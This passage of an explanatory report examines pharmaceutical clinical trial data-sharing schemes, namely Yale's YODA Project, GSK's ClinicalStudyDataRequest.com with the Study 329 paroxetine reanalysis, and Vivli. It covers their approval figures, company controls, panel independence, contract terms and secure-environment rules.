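Ross and colleagues published detailed figures for August 2018, almost four years after the offer opened. Ross gave newer figures in his April 2024 talk.

| | August 2018 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials listed | 270 | 459 |
| Share of listed trials requested at least once | 67.8% | 89.5% |
| Requests received | 100 | 385 |
| Approved | 90 | 368 |
| Under review | 2 | 4 |
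| Withdrawn or closed | 8 | 11 |
| Rejected | 0 | 2 |
| Papers published | 12 | 119 |

Researchers have requested a large share of the listed trials, but that share is a little misleading as a measure of demand. Yale started with a selection of recent trials that it expected to interest researchers and added others on request, so many trials are on the list only because somebody wanted them.

Finishing the research proved much harder than getting permission. By August 2018, 82 of the 90 approved projects had received access. Only 11 had led to a publication and another 7 had an article under peer review, while researchers had given up on 19. Some of those researchers had other commitments or ran out of time, as with the Medtronic data, and others lacked the statistical skill to work in the secure system. The lenient rule on statisticians seems to have let in some teams that could not finish.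 Most of the remaining projects were still under way, so the 2018 figures understate what the projects eventually produced.

Ross later said that many researchers had treated the data as an "extra" project. Yale responded by stressing that researchers had to report their results and checking each year whether they were still working on their projects and needed access.

The two rejections in the 2024 column explain why accounts of the project seem to contradict each other. Ross and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Yale had rejected no requests, whereas Johnson & Johnson's *Advancing clinical trial data sharing through the Yale University Open Data Access* states only that Yale has approved "the majority" of them. Yale rejected its first two requests between August 2018 and April 2024. Ross explained that requests usually failed because the data were unavailable or could not be adequately de-identified,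 so privacy had become an obstacle by 2024, though it had not been one in 2018.

Even so, Yale had approved 368 of the 370 requests on which it had reached a decision. That count leaves out researchers who dropped out earlier. Many had inquired about trials and learned that they were unavailable, and others withdrew when they learned that the data or the software would not suit their project. Yale also sends weak proposals back for revision instead of rejecting them. It asked for changes to 36 of the first 100, and two of those were never resubmitted. By 2024 about a quarter of proposals needed scientific revision.

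More recent totals are less consistent. Johnson & Johnson's *Ten years of YODA* (2024) counted 433 approved proposals and 154 publications in November 2024, while Clinical Leader gave 431 approvals and 157 publications as of January 1, 2025. Total approvals should not fall, so at least one figure is slightly off. Both are far above the 368 that Ross reported in April 2024. Yale had approved about three requests a month until then and would have needed to approve about nine a month to reach 433 by November, so either demand rose sharply or the company counted differently.

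By January 2026 the YODA Project listed more than 500 trials, and 166 research projects had produced 215 publications, according to Yale School of Public Health. Fewer than two in five approved projects had therefore published, even if Yale had approved none in the previous year. Many of the others are recent and may still publish. At least one publication informed global guidance on treating drug-resistant tuberculosis. Lawrence Mbuagbaw of McMaster University used Johnson & Johnson's data to review the company's tuberculosis drug bedaquiline for the World Health Organization.

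### Checking the SMART-AF trial

Only 24 of the first 100 requests aimed, at least in part, to check earlier findings. One of those concerned SMART-AF, a trial of a Johnson & Johnson catheter for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Doctors use the catheter to destroy small areas of heart tissue that set off the irregular beats, and a sensor measures how hard its tip presses on the heart. The trial recruited 172 patients at 21 sites in 2011 and had no comparison group.

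Gay, Baldridge and Huffman tried to reproduce the trial's published results (*Feasibility, Process, and Outcomes of Cardiovascular Clinical Trial Data Sharing*, 2017). They used the trial's datasets, a guide to the variables, the case report file and the statistical analysis plan. It took them 11 months from submitting the proposal to finishing the analysis, and more than half of that time passed before the analysis began.

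Their main results were close to the published ones. The share of patients free of abnormal rhythms after a year was 74.0 percent in one analysis and 76.4 percent in the other. The reanalysis found a success rate about ten percentage points higher than the original report, but both estimates were imprecise because there were so few patients, and their ranges overlapped. Harmful events were rare in both analyses.

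The team could not reproduce the analyses of contact force, meaning how hard the catheter pressed, or the regression models, which relate patients' outcomes to other factors. In a 2017 interview, *Cardiovascular Study Demonstrates Clinical Trial Data Sharing Is Feasible*, Gay said the main reason was that data were missing or the team could not find them. This is a serious gap because sensing contact force is the catheter's special feature, and a doctor deciding whether it helps patients would have wanted those analyses checked.

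Ross told his audience in 2024 that replication studies using the project's data had supported the original findings. SMART-AF's main results fit that description, but a failure to reproduce an analysis neither supports nor undermines it. Gay wanted sponsors to share not only their data but also their statistical code, which would show outsiders how the original team had built each variable. He also argued that more researchers would use the data if they could download it.

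### What researchers proposed and what they published

Yale posts the proposals, so others can compare them with the papers that follow. *Assessment of Concordance Between Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project Data Requests*, by Vazquez, Ross and colleagues, compares the two for 48 requests for Johnson & Johnson data that had led to at least one journal article by October 2021.

The paper's overall objective matched the proposal's fully in 33 cases and partly in 13. The primary endpoints, the main outcomes a study sets out to measure, matched fully in 31, and the statistical methods were broadly the same in 39. But 17 papers used fewer trials than the researchers had requested, and no paper matched its proposal in every respect.

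These findings are less favorable than those of Ross and colleagues, who claimed in 2018 that every project submitted for publication had described the analyses in its proposal. The later comparison covered more papers and applied a stricter test that checked individual trials and endpoints.

Some differences are unavoidable, because researchers write their proposals before they see the data and may then discover that a trial did not measure a variable they need. But a researcher could also drop a trial or change an endpoint because the first result was dull or inconvenient. Readers can't tell which happened if the paper does not mention the change. Vazquez and colleagues recommended that researchers explain such changes in their papers, and that reviewers compare each paper with the original request.

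### How far Yale's independence goes

Yale decides on requests, but it depends on Johnson & Johnson for money. The project's current partners are Johnson & Johnson and Kenvue, which used to be Johnson & Johnson's consumer business. If Johnson & Johnson left, Yale would lose most of the trials it offers and probably most of the project's income, so it has a reason to keep the company content. Yale has approved nearly every request, so there is little sign that this has led it to turn researchers away. We can't tell from the approval rate how Yale would act if the company strongly objected to a particular project, though hiding applicants' names makes such a conflict less likely.

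Johnson & Johnson's control over which trials are available is a bigger limit. Its conditions exclude whole categories of trials, and its list of exceptions includes "regulatory, legal, contractual, or other limitations", which could cover a great deal. When a researcher asks for a trial that is not already in the secure system, the company also assesses whether it can share the data legally and how much work this would take. By August 2018 these rules and practical limits had made 83 trials unavailable, while Yale's scientific review had not led to any rejections. The Future of Privacy Forum's statement that the company "can't restrict sharing data with researchers for any reason" is therefore too strong.

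Outsiders can check this list better than they could check Medtronic's, because most of the trials appear in public registries. No registry listed the patient records that Medtronic had misfiled. A researcher who finds a trial missing from Yale's list can ask for it by its registration number. Yale publishes its answers to these inquiries, with the reasons, and some trials that were once unavailable have since become available.

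The people who run the project also wrote most of the evidence about it. Fourteen people wrote the 2018 review, including both of YODA's founders, several Johnson & Johnson employees and Medtronic's Richard Kuntz. Three Johnson & Johnson employees also worked on the comparison of proposals with papers. To their credit, these insiders reported the abandoned projects, the complaints about the secure system and the mismatches between proposals and papers. Yale also posts the individual requests, so an outsider could recount most of the figures. Broader judgements, such as whether a replication supported the original trial, are harder to check that way. Gay and his colleagues, who were outside users of the system, were more critical of it and concluded that sharing would work better on platforms with fewer access restrictions.

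## GSK, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com and the reanalysis of Study 329

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), a British drug company, began taking requests for its trial data in May 2013, more than a year before Johnson & Johnson began taking them through Yale. GSK kept much more control over the process than Johnson & Johnson did. It built the website, chose the trials and appointed the panel that judged the requests. In January 2014 four other companies joined, and the site became ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, where researchers could request data from several companies' trials in a single proposal.

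In July 2012, GSK agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges in the United States and pay $3 billion to settle a fraud case, partly over its promotion of the antidepressant paroxetine for patients under 18, a use the FDA had not approved. Nisen and Rockhold (2013), in *Access to Patient-Level Data from GlaxoSmithKline Clinical Trials*, explained the new site on the company's behalf and called sharing the data "the right thing to do", but did not mention the case. One of the paroxetine trials, Study 329, soon became a test of what outsiders could do with GSK's records.

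### What GSK offered

The site opened with about 200 trials that had begun since 2007, and GSK promised to add its global trials back to December 2000. The list covered medicines approved in any country and those GSK had stopped developing. Johnson & Johnson's terms exclude abandoned drugs, though trials of these drugs may be the only record of why they failed. GSK gave researchers the data as collected and the dataset it had analysed for regulators, so anyone checking a published result could start from the company's own variables. Most users of the YODA Project have to rebuild such variables themselves.

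To protect patients, GSK replaced birth dates with ages, shifted all other dates, and destroyed the key linking the shared records to the originals. It also removed free text, such as a doctor's own description of a side effect. Without the doctor's words, an outsider checking safety cannot tell whether the company put a side effect in the right category. Researchers had access for twelve months and could download their results but not the data, as in the system that Johnson & Johnson later used.

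Nisen and Rockhold opposed simply publishing the data. Besides the risk to privacy, they feared that poor analyses would cause false alarms about safety or false hopes of benefit. They expected each research team to include a statistician. Research also had to concern the medicine or disease in the original trial, because patients had usually consented only to that. They conceded that a closed site prevented researchers from combining GSK's data with other companies' data, and hoped that a body with no part in producing the data would eventually take custody of it.

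That has happened only in part. *Advancing Human Healthcare Through Accessible Trial Data and Analytics* (2020), the shared site's account of its history, names Boehringer Ingelheim, Roche, Sanofi and ViiV Healthcare as GSK's first partners. SAS supplied a shared, secure environment for analyzing the data. The software firm ideaPoint owns and operates the website, but each company still decides which of its trials to list.

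### Where the companies kept control

A company can stop a request at several points. If a trial is not on the list, the researcher must ask the sponsor whether it is available. In the first year, researchers asked for 97 unlisted GSK trials and gained approval for 74, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Data Sharing One Year Later* (2014). GSK later published its reasons for turning down such inquiries, in *Reasons why access cannot be provided (enquiries for GSK studies)*:

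| Reason | Trials |
|---|---|
| No data available | 29 |
| No journal had yet accepted the results | 22 |
| GSK lacked the legal authority to share | 21 |
| Documents in a foreign language | 9 |
| Medicine neither approved nor terminated | 3 |
| Rare disease, with a risk of re-identification | 2 |

Privacy explains very few of these refusals, as at Yale in the early years. The 22 unpublished trials are more troubling, because outsiders have few other ways to examine a trial that has no journal article. GSK did say that it would list trials once it had given up on publishing them.

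The company then checks whether each full proposal meets its requirements. By February 2017 the site had rejected only 14 proposals at this stage, mostly because the applicants were not asking for patient-level data, as So and Knoppers (2017) reported in *Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data*. Some of the reasons listed on the site's page *Did Not Meet Requirements* call for more judgement. Sanofi turned down one proposal because the product was going through regulatory procedures. GSK turned down another because the researchers did not plan to publish their model or code in a way that allowed broad non-commercial use.

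The independent review panel judges the proposal only after this check. If the panel approves it, the researcher's institution signs a data use agreement with the sponsor. At Yale, by contrast, the university makes the final decision and is the other party to the contract.

The site also gave "a small number of sponsors" the right to veto requests on commercial grounds, hoping to persuade more companies to take part (Strom, Buyse and colleagues, 2016, *Data Sharing*). It strongly discouraged them from using the veto, and none had done so by the end of 2015. This is weak evidence that a veto is harmless, because almost nobody had asked for data to challenge a company's findings. It does suggest that the companies wanted the veto mainly as insurance.

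GSK's wording also leaves it room to refuse requests. The data statement in *A first-in-class leucyl-tRNA synthetase inhibitor, ganfeborole, for rifampicin-susceptible tuberculosis*, a 2024 paper on one of the company's tuberculosis drugs, offers access to researchers whose requests are "approved by an independent panel and accepted by GSK". Applicants can't tell from this whether GSK's acceptance is a formality.

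### Who chose the panel

GSK appointed the panel's first four members. Brian Strom, an expert on drug safety, was the chair, and the other members were Marc Buyse, John Hughes and Bartha Knoppers. In *Panel member information* (2013), Strom disclosed that he had consulted for GSK, 14 other companies and PhRMA within the previous three years.

Other disclosures were less complete. Mayo-Wilson, Doshi and Dickersin (2015), in *Are manufacturers sharing data as promised?*, compared the members' statements on the site with their 2014 disclosures to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On the site, one member listed no financial interests and another did not list consulting fees from GSK. In the journal, three members reported personal fees, and the fourth chaired a company that had a contract with GSK. Experts in drug trials often work for drug companies, so these ties do not show that the panel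 favoured GSK, but they are a reason people outside the industry might not have regarded it as independent.

The members recommended a new panel separate from GSK. In March 2015 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, took over administering the panel. It recruited new members, who began reviewing proposals that December. By then, the original four had reviewed every proposal submitted up to mid-November.

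Wellcome's arrival dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest, but the companies still controlled their lists of trials, requirements and contracts. Wellcome also acquired a stake of its own in April 2018, when it, the Gates Foundation, Cancer Research UK and the UK's Medical Research Council joined the site as funders whose researchers could list their trials. This is a much weaker conflict than GSK's, since Wellcome has no drugs to sell.

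### The panel's first years

The panel members published two accounts of their work in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the first, from 2014, they reported approving 36 requests between May 2013 and May 2014. The largest request covered 11 trials. Some teams wanted to find risk factors or biological markers, and others wanted to compare treatments or test statistical methods.

It is not entirely clear how strict the panel meant to be. Krol (2014), in *Review Board Shares Insight Into GSK's Trial Transparency Program*, reported that the panel's default was to grant access without considering a request's scientific merits. According to Applied Clinical Trials, the panel's purpose was to accept or reject proposals based on their scientific rationale and relevance to medicine or patient care. The panel also had instructions to screen out "rogue reanalysis" by people who lacked the necessary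 expertise or had conflicts of interest. In practice, it mostly asked for more information.

By the time of the second account, in 2016, the site listed 3,049 trials from 13 companies. The table shows that account's figures beside those from So and Knoppers, and Knoppers worked on both. The So and Knoppers figures cover an overlapping period and include the first year or so of the Wellcome panel.

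| | May 2013 to November 2015 | June 2014 to February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 177 | 172 |
| Approved | 144 | 142, of which 37 with conditions |
| Declined with advice to resubmit | None reported | 17 |
| Declined outright | 0 | 2 |
| Withdrawn | 33 | 5 |
| Under review or invalid | 0 | 6 |

All 33 withdrawals in the first column came after the panel had asked for more details. In 27 cases the researchers submitted a new proposal because they needed data from additional trials. If the 177 include these new versions, as seems likely, they represent only about 150 separate projects, nearly all of which succeeded. The refusals in the second column may mean that Wellcome's panel was stricter, or only that the site had begun to use "declined" for proposals that the first panel would have treated as withdrawn.

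The companies' decisions about unlisted trials were a bigger obstacle than the panel, which had refused nobody. In the 177 proposals, researchers asked for data from 237 trials that were not yet listed on the site. They gained access to 179 of them, so about a quarter remained closed.

Some approved projects also had not received data. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues noted that the panel's first-year report counted 36 approvals but only 13 projects that had received data. In September 2015 the site reported that 58 projects had received data. The approved projects without data were presumably waiting for a contract or for the sponsor to prepare the data.

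By 2016, the 144 approved proposals had produced only one published paper, and four more manuscripts were with journals. Strom and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers to find out why, but only 24 replied. Of these, 13 were still analysing the data, 3 had finished, and 8 were still waiting for approval or a contract. Some complained that working behind a firewall was burdensome and made it hard to combine data from different sources. Strom and colleagues concluded that "true data sharing" would be better than access through a dedicated website. GSK had spent millions of dollars on the system, according to Rutgers, Strom's university.

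The results improved with time. The site's 2020 account reports more than 560 requests since the launch, and gives the number of published studies as both "nearly 60" and 70. The average wait between submitting a request and getting the data fell from 200 days in 2018 to 139 in 2019. One project, led from the University of Liverpool, pooled patient records to make 45 comparisons between epilepsy drugs, including some drugs that no trial had tested against each other. The site says the findings now influence treatment guidelines. Morten and colleagues therefore seem too harsh in saying that industry-funded schemes "failed to spark useful research".

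Their other complaint, that these schemes did little to restrain the industry, is harder to rebut with the panel's figures. Only 3 of the 177 proposals set out to confirm a trial's original results, an early sign of the lack of reanalyses that Jeffrey Drazen remarked on in 2023. Strom added that the lawsuits that companies had feared had not happened either.

### Study 329 and the 2001 article

One team did set out to check a published result, from Study 329. SmithKline Beecham, which later merged into GSK, ran this trial of paroxetine in adolescents with major depression. From 1994, twelve psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18. They randomly assigned 93 to paroxetine, 95 to imipramine (an older antidepressant) and 87 to a placebo. The main phase lasted eight weeks.

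Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 in a leading journal of child psychiatry, reporting that paroxetine was safe and effective. A medical communications company wrote every draft of the article, with limited input from the named authors, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an essay on medical ghostwriting that draws on documents released in a lawsuit. SmithKline Beecham then sent copies of the article to doctors who were already prescribing the drug to adolescents. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports that in 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trials of paroxetine in young people.

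In June 2013 an international group of researchers asked GSK whether it would publish a corrected version of the Study 329 article. The group had started an initiative called RIAT ("restoring invisible and abandoned trials"), under which outsiders could rewrite a trial's report if its sponsor would not. GSK did not offer to correct the article, so seven researchers took on the job without dedicated funding. They published their findings as *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) in the *BMJ*, a British medical journal.

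### Getting the data and working through the "periscope"

Much of what the team needed was already public. GSK had posted the clinical study report on its website, along with appendices that listed each patient's side effects. The researchers sent GSK their plan for the analysis on October 28, 2013, and GSK approved it on December 4. They could then use the electronic patient-level data in the company's secure analysis environment.

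They also wanted the case report forms, on which clinic staff had recorded each patient's progress. The Institute of Medicine committee later judged this kind of raw data too burdensome to share in most cases. Study 329 was also older than the trials GSK had promised to list. After long correspondence, GSK posted the forms of all 275 patients, about 77,000 pages, for the team to read on a remote desktop.

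The researchers called this system the "periscope" because they had to look at everything through a single small window. To check whether the drug worked, they had to copy figures between several spreadsheets that barely fitted on the screen. The forms were harder to work with, because the team could see only one page at a time and could not print, annotate or sort the pages. It also could not prepare sets of forms for several people to classify independently, which would have reduced the risk of bias. In effect, one person had to do the reading, with a colleague helping on doubtful cases.

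The team took about a thousand hours to read the forms of 93 patients, a third of the total. It chose the 85 patients who had left the trial early and 8 others known to have become suicidal. At least a thousand pages were missing from these forms, with no pattern the team could find. The full project took two years, during which team members exchanged 250,000 words of emails.

### No clear benefit

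The trial's protocol named two main outcomes, both based on the Hamilton depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52, with higher scores indicating worse depression. The first was the average fall in the score, and the second was the share of patients who "responded", meaning their score fell by at least half or to 8 or lower. The company had decided in advance that a difference of 4 points between drug and placebo would matter to patients.

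| After eight weeks | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in score | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Patients who responded | 66.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% |

Patients on paroxetine therefore improved by 1.6 points more than those on placebo, well short of 4. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, nor were the differences in the protocol's secondary outcomes. These figures use each patient's last available score, as the protocol required. At the request of the *BMJ*'s reviewers, Le Noury and colleagues also tried a newer method of filling in missing scores and got the same result.

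The 2001 article reported success by relying on four outcomes that were not in the protocol, which were the only ones with significant results. According to the company's report, these outcomes were in an analysis plan dated about two months before anyone learned which patient had received which treatment. The team repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never received it. The company had also compared each drug with placebo directly, although the protocol allowed those comparisons only if a test of all three groups together found a difference, and that test found none.

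The team didn't need the secure site for any of this. Its figures for the drug's effect matched those in the public clinical study report. Anyone who compared that report with the protocol could have found the problem. Jureidini, one of the team's seven members, had published a critique of the trial's selective reporting in 2008.

The result also does not settle whether antidepressants help adolescents, because it comes from a single trial whose patients had been depressed for more than a year on average. More than a decade later, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, still described the evidence for this age group as sparse and its safety reporting as incomplete.

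### More harm than the article had reported

The differences were much larger for side effects. The table compares the 2001 article, the company's clinical study report and the reanalysis.

| | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events: 2001 article | 265 | 340 | 207 |
| Adverse events: company report | 338 | 493 | 277 |
| Adverse events: reanalysis | 481 | 552 | 330 |
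| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour: 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The same: company report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| The same: reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The article left out any side effect that affected fewer than 5 percent of patients. This rule can hide a common problem if doctors describe it in different words. One patient's agitation might count as "anxiety" and another's as "nervousness", so neither category reaches the threshold. The article also put psychiatric side effects in the same category as headaches and dizziness, which are common on any treatment. Headaches and dizziness made up 77 percent of that category in the placebo group. Once the team separated the psychiatric events from the headaches and dizziness, it counted 103 psychiatric events on paroxetine and 24 on placebo.

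The classification of side effects also mattered. SmithKline Beecham had used its own system, which filed suicidal behaviour under "emotional lability". The team went back to the doctors' original words and classified them with MedDRA, the standard international medical dictionary, without knowing which treatment each patient had taken. Patients on paroxetine had 32 psychiatric events that the trial's doctors had rated as severe, compared with 6 among patients on placebo.

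The article's figures already gave cause for concern. Five patients on paroxetine showed suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, compared with one on placebo. The reanalysis found eleven compared with two. The ratio hardly changed, but the larger numbers make chance a less likely explanation, and the plain label makes the problem much harder to overlook. Keller and colleagues had also reported 11 serious adverse events on paroxetine, but added that the treating doctors attributed only one to the drug.

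*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* says the case report forms made this reclassification possible, but the team's figures suggest they played a smaller part. The team found the 481 events on paroxetine, and the eleven patients, in the clinical study report and its appendices. The thousand hours spent reading the case report forms added 23 events on paroxetine, 17 on imipramine and 10 on placebo. In these patients, the company's listings had missed 14 percent of events on paroxetine and 13 percent on placebo, so careless copying did not by itself make the drug look safer.

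The forms were more useful for learning why patients had left the trial. The company had attributed none of the early withdrawals from the paroxetine group to suicidal behaviour, while the team attributed five. An outsider needed the original records for this because the company had written detailed accounts only of patients whose side effects it considered serious or the reason they left.

### GSK's reply and the team's own conflicts

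GSK defended the article in correspondence with Jureidini in 2013, before the team had done its analysis. It wrote that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and denied that it was false, fraudulent or misleading. People can honestly hold a mistaken view, so this defence does not answer the objection that the authors had changed the outcomes.

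The team also had an interest in the dispute. David Healy had been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jureidini for his opinion on GSK documents in a class action over Study 329. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledged that readers might suspect bias, since doubts about the article had brought some of them together. They followed the company's original protocol, put their data and code online and invited others to reach different conclusions. Some of their decisions are debatable. They note that the count of suicidal behaviour would change if three particular patients, or events after treatment ended, were classified differently. They also ran no statistical tests on harms, because they knew of no valid way to interpret such tests.

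GSK deserves some credit for giving 77,000 pages to people who had helped its opponents in court. A stricter reading of the panel's instruction to screen out analysts with conflicts of interest could have excluded them. The people most willing to spend a thousand unpaid hours checking a company's work are often those who already distrust it, so a broker that excludes them will lose much of the checking. If they have to disclose their interests and publish their methods, as this team did, readers can allow for bias and still have the findings.

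### Companies move to Vivli

ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com had 14 drug companies at its peak in 2018 and 13 in 2020. Vivli, a non-profit rival, opened in 2018, and several sponsors have since moved to it or begun to use both.

- GSK, which started the site, referred researchers in 2024 to two shared portals. One of them is Vivli, where it lists its global trials back to December 2000.
- Novartis lists trials on both sites, according to its page on Vivli.
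- Sanofi has also published its terms on both.
- Bayer has stopped accepting requests through ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com. A December 2025 paper on its prostate cancer drug, *Effects of Prior Local Therapy by Radical Prostatectomy or Radiotherapy*, directs researchers to Vivli and states that Bayer takes no part in the panel's decisions.
- Roche, one of the first five sponsors, now also sends researchers to Vivli. Its data statement in *Werner helicase inhibitor for advanced microsatellite instability solid tumors*, a September 2026 trial report, estimates that approval there usually takes two to five months.

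The companies' statements give the new address but don't explain the move. A likely reason is that a shared platform becomes more useful as companies join and less useful as they leave, since researchers want to combine trials of competing drugs in one place. In 2020 ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com was already calling for platforms to connect with one another so that researchers could combine trials listed on different platforms.

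## Vivli: one platform for many owners

In 2018 a researcher who wanted to pool trials from several companies might have had to apply through several schemes. Besides the YODA Project and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, Pfizer and Celgene each had a scheme, Bristol Myers Squibb had one with Duke University, and others covered cancer trials or research funded by the US government. Rebecca Li, who heads Vivli, listed them in a presentation and called the result "a fractured, disconnected approach". The schemes had different forms, reviewers and contracts. Worse, their separate secure environments kept researchers from combining patient-level data, as some of Yale's early users had found.

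Vivli lists trials from many owners in one catalogue. Researchers apply on one form, sign one contract and can analyse all the data in one place. Each owner still decides for itself on each request.

### A platform its members pay for

Healthcare Innovation's *Vivli Launches Clinical Research Data-Sharing Platform* (2018) traces Vivli to 2013, when the Multi-Regional Clinical Trials Center (MRCT Center), a policy centre of Harvard University and Brigham and Women's Hospital, began designing a global system for sharing trial data. Volunteers worked on it for five years. The platform opened on July 19, 2018, with 2,500 trials from 15 organisations. Grants from three American foundations funded its development, according to Vivli's launch announcement. PhRMA also backed it, according to Southey's *PhRMA-backed data sharing platform looks to engage with CROs, sponsors* (2018). Five years earlier,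 PhRMA had opposed the European Medicines Agency's plan to release patient-level data itself, but on Vivli, PhRMA's members could share data and keep the right to refuse.

Vivli is a Massachusetts non-profit corporation with its own board, which Steve Kern chairs. Its members include drug companies, universities and charities, and their contributions support the platform. By October 2026, 59 organisations were contributing data. Membership includes a yearly allocation of requests, which suggests a company may pay more if researchers often request its trials.

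Members' representatives also sit on a steering committee that discusses Vivli's operations, governance and policy, according to Vivli's *Share NIH-Funded Data*. An external advisory committee includes academics and people from patient groups and the World Health Organization. The owners supply both the data and much of the money, although Vivli calls itself a neutral broker. A researcher who only uses data has less influence.

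### A request to several companies

A team that wants to compare drugs from three companies can find their trials in the catalogue and request them all on a single form, which asks for the research question, the statistical analysis plan, the funding, the publication plan and the qualifications of everyone involved. If a trial is not in the catalogue, the team can send an enquiry, which the owner answers at its discretion. The team must include a qualified statistician, which Yale did not require.

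Vivli's staff check that the form is complete and pass it to all three companies, which have a target of 21 days to respond. Each can let the request through, ask for changes or refuse. Vivli's 2026 guide for data owners lists the permitted reasons for refusal, and several do not concern whether the company is able to share the data. For example, a company may refuse because the project competes with its own publication plans, lacks "clear scientific merit" or has a "commercial or litigious" aim. The company must list any reason it uses on its public page, which it fills in itself.

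Once a company has let the request through, it can leave the decision to others. Some companies use Vivli's independent review panel, while others may choose a different reviewer, as Johnson & Johnson does with Yale. Under Vivli's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025), the panel has a chair and three members with expertise in areas such as statistics, clinical trials and ethics, as well as a lay perspective. The panel has 30 days to judge the scientific rationale, the methods, the publication plan, the plain-English summary, and the researchers' qualifications and conflicts of interest. If its members disagree, the chair decides. Companies cannot overturn the panel's decision.

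This independence is limited because companies screen requests first and can reject one before the panel sees it. Pfizer has a partial remedy. According to Pfizer's *Data requests*, if the company rejects a proposal on scientific merit, it sends the proposal and a record of its refusal to an independent panel, which makes the final decision. Pfizer can still refuse for other reasons.

The panel has also moved closer to the companies financially. The Wellcome Trust once provided it, as it did for ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com. Now Vivli pays the panel members for each review, on the companies' behalf. An independent consultant runs the panel's secretariat, which helps keep the panel separate from the companies, but Vivli relies partly on their money, whereas Wellcome had its own. Vivli's *Wellcome Trust IRP Charter* (2020) also let the secretariat call in specialists on the disease in question.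 The 2025 charter doesn't mention them.

### When one owner refuses

If one of the three companies refuses, the project can continue. Vivli waits until every owner has recorded a decision, and the researchers may then remove the refused trials and go ahead with the rest. Each company can therefore keep its own drug out of the comparison, which could bias a pooled analysis. If the company with the least favorable results refuses, the remaining trials will make that type of drug look better than it is.

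Vivli's *Reasons for denial* (2026) lists the company, project and reason for each refusal, so readers of a pooled study can check whether companies withheld trials from it. One team wanted to know whether changes in the coronary arteries predict heart attacks and other major events. Pfizer, Regeneron and Bristol Myers Squibb each refused to share at least one trial, saying it was outside their policies. Another team asked for cancer trials to study how body mass index affects survival. Regeneron replied that one trial had not collected the necessary data, while Roche withheld seven because of legal, contractual or consent provisions.

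The stated reasons often explain little. In April 2026 the list had 74 entries under legal, contractual or consent provisions, 39 of them from Roche. The category is so broad that an outsider cannot tell whether a law, a partner's contract or the patients' consent forms prevented sharing. Pfizer refused to share data from 16 trials with a project on why patients respond to antidepressants or placebo. The list puts that refusal under a heading that covers both "commercial or litigious" aims and requests that are out of scope, although nothing in the project's title suggests a lawsuit or a product.

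A few of the refused projects seem to have been checks on earlier work. Regeneron withheld two trials from a team that planned to reanalyse survival in the main trials of cancer drugs, and Pfizer withheld one from a reanalysis of treatments for a fungal infection. Boehringer Ingelheim refused a project that would have measured how easily someone could re-identify patients in anonymised data. Companies also refused many ordinary medical research projects, so these few cases are poor evidence that they single out their critics.

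### One contract for all the data

The researcher's institution signs a single data use agreement with Vivli that covers every owner's trials. Colleagues at other institutions need their own copy of the agreement to see the data. Vivli completes the agreement only after all the owners and reviewers have approved the project, and the owners then supply any data not already on the platform. Vivli negotiated the text at length with the owners and won't change it for researchers. This avoids the many drafts that slowed Yale's early agreements, but researchers who don't accept the terms can't get the data.

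Some of those terms, such as the ban on identifying participants and the duty to make results public, resemble Yale's. Vivli's 2025 agreement also requires researchers to report any safety concern within 24 hours and to send Vivli each manuscript at least 30 days before they submit it. The owners may comment on the science, but researchers don't have to act on the comments.

Other terms favour the owners more:

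- Researchers must delete an owner's confidential information from a manuscript if the owner asks. The definition includes trial protocols and reports, so a strict owner might object to a paper that quotes an unpublished protocol to show that the original authors changed their outcomes.
- If the researchers invent something, each owner whose data they used gets a free, permanent licence to use the invention with its own data and drugs. It also gets 180 days in which to open negotiations for exclusive rights.
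- The owners count as third-party beneficiaries, meaning that the contract is for their benefit even though they do not sign it.

US law also limits who can use Vivli, which describes itself as global but is incorporated in the United States. Researchers must tell Vivli if they or their institution are based in, or controlled from, a "country of concern", such as China, Russia or Iran. Vivli may then reduce the data it provides, or end the agreement if it decides that continuing would break a US Justice Department rule on sensitive personal data. Chinese researchers have used the platform. In November 2025 Vivli congratulated one at Beijing Friendship Hospital on an analysis of a liver cancer trial.

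### The secure environment and the Five Safes

Most of the controls that protect patients are in Vivli's secure analysis environment. Vivli organises them under the Five Safes, a framework for giving researchers access to sensitive data that the UK's Office for National Statistics started and other governments and institutions refined. Vivli gives several examples of each, such as these:

- **Safe projects:** the team must submit a statistical analysis plan.
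- **Safe people:** every researcher must belong to an accredited research institution.
- **Safe settings:** the environment has no connection to the internet.
- **Safe data:** Vivli accepts only anonymised data, and keeps no record inside the environment of how the owner anonymised them.
- **Safe outputs:** an automated check and then a second review screen every file of results before it leaves.

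An owner can anonymise a trial once and store that version for every approved project, which makes access faster. It can also prepare a new version for each project after reading the team's plan. This takes longer but could preserve a variable that the team needs and the owner would otherwise have removed.

Researchers can bring in data from trials held elsewhere if they listed those trials in the proposal, which solves the problem Yale's early users had. They must anonymise the data first and have the right to use them. They can also bring their own software if it runs without the internet.

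Vivli also scores the risk of projects that train AI models on the data, based on the type of model, the data that go into it and whether the team wants to take the finished model away. The owner can add up to three points for its own concerns, including the risk of helping a competitor, and must refuse any request that scores more than 12. Teams may take simpler machine-learning models out of the environment, but not neural networks or large language models, presumably because these can retain details of the records they learned from.

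### Downloads and charges

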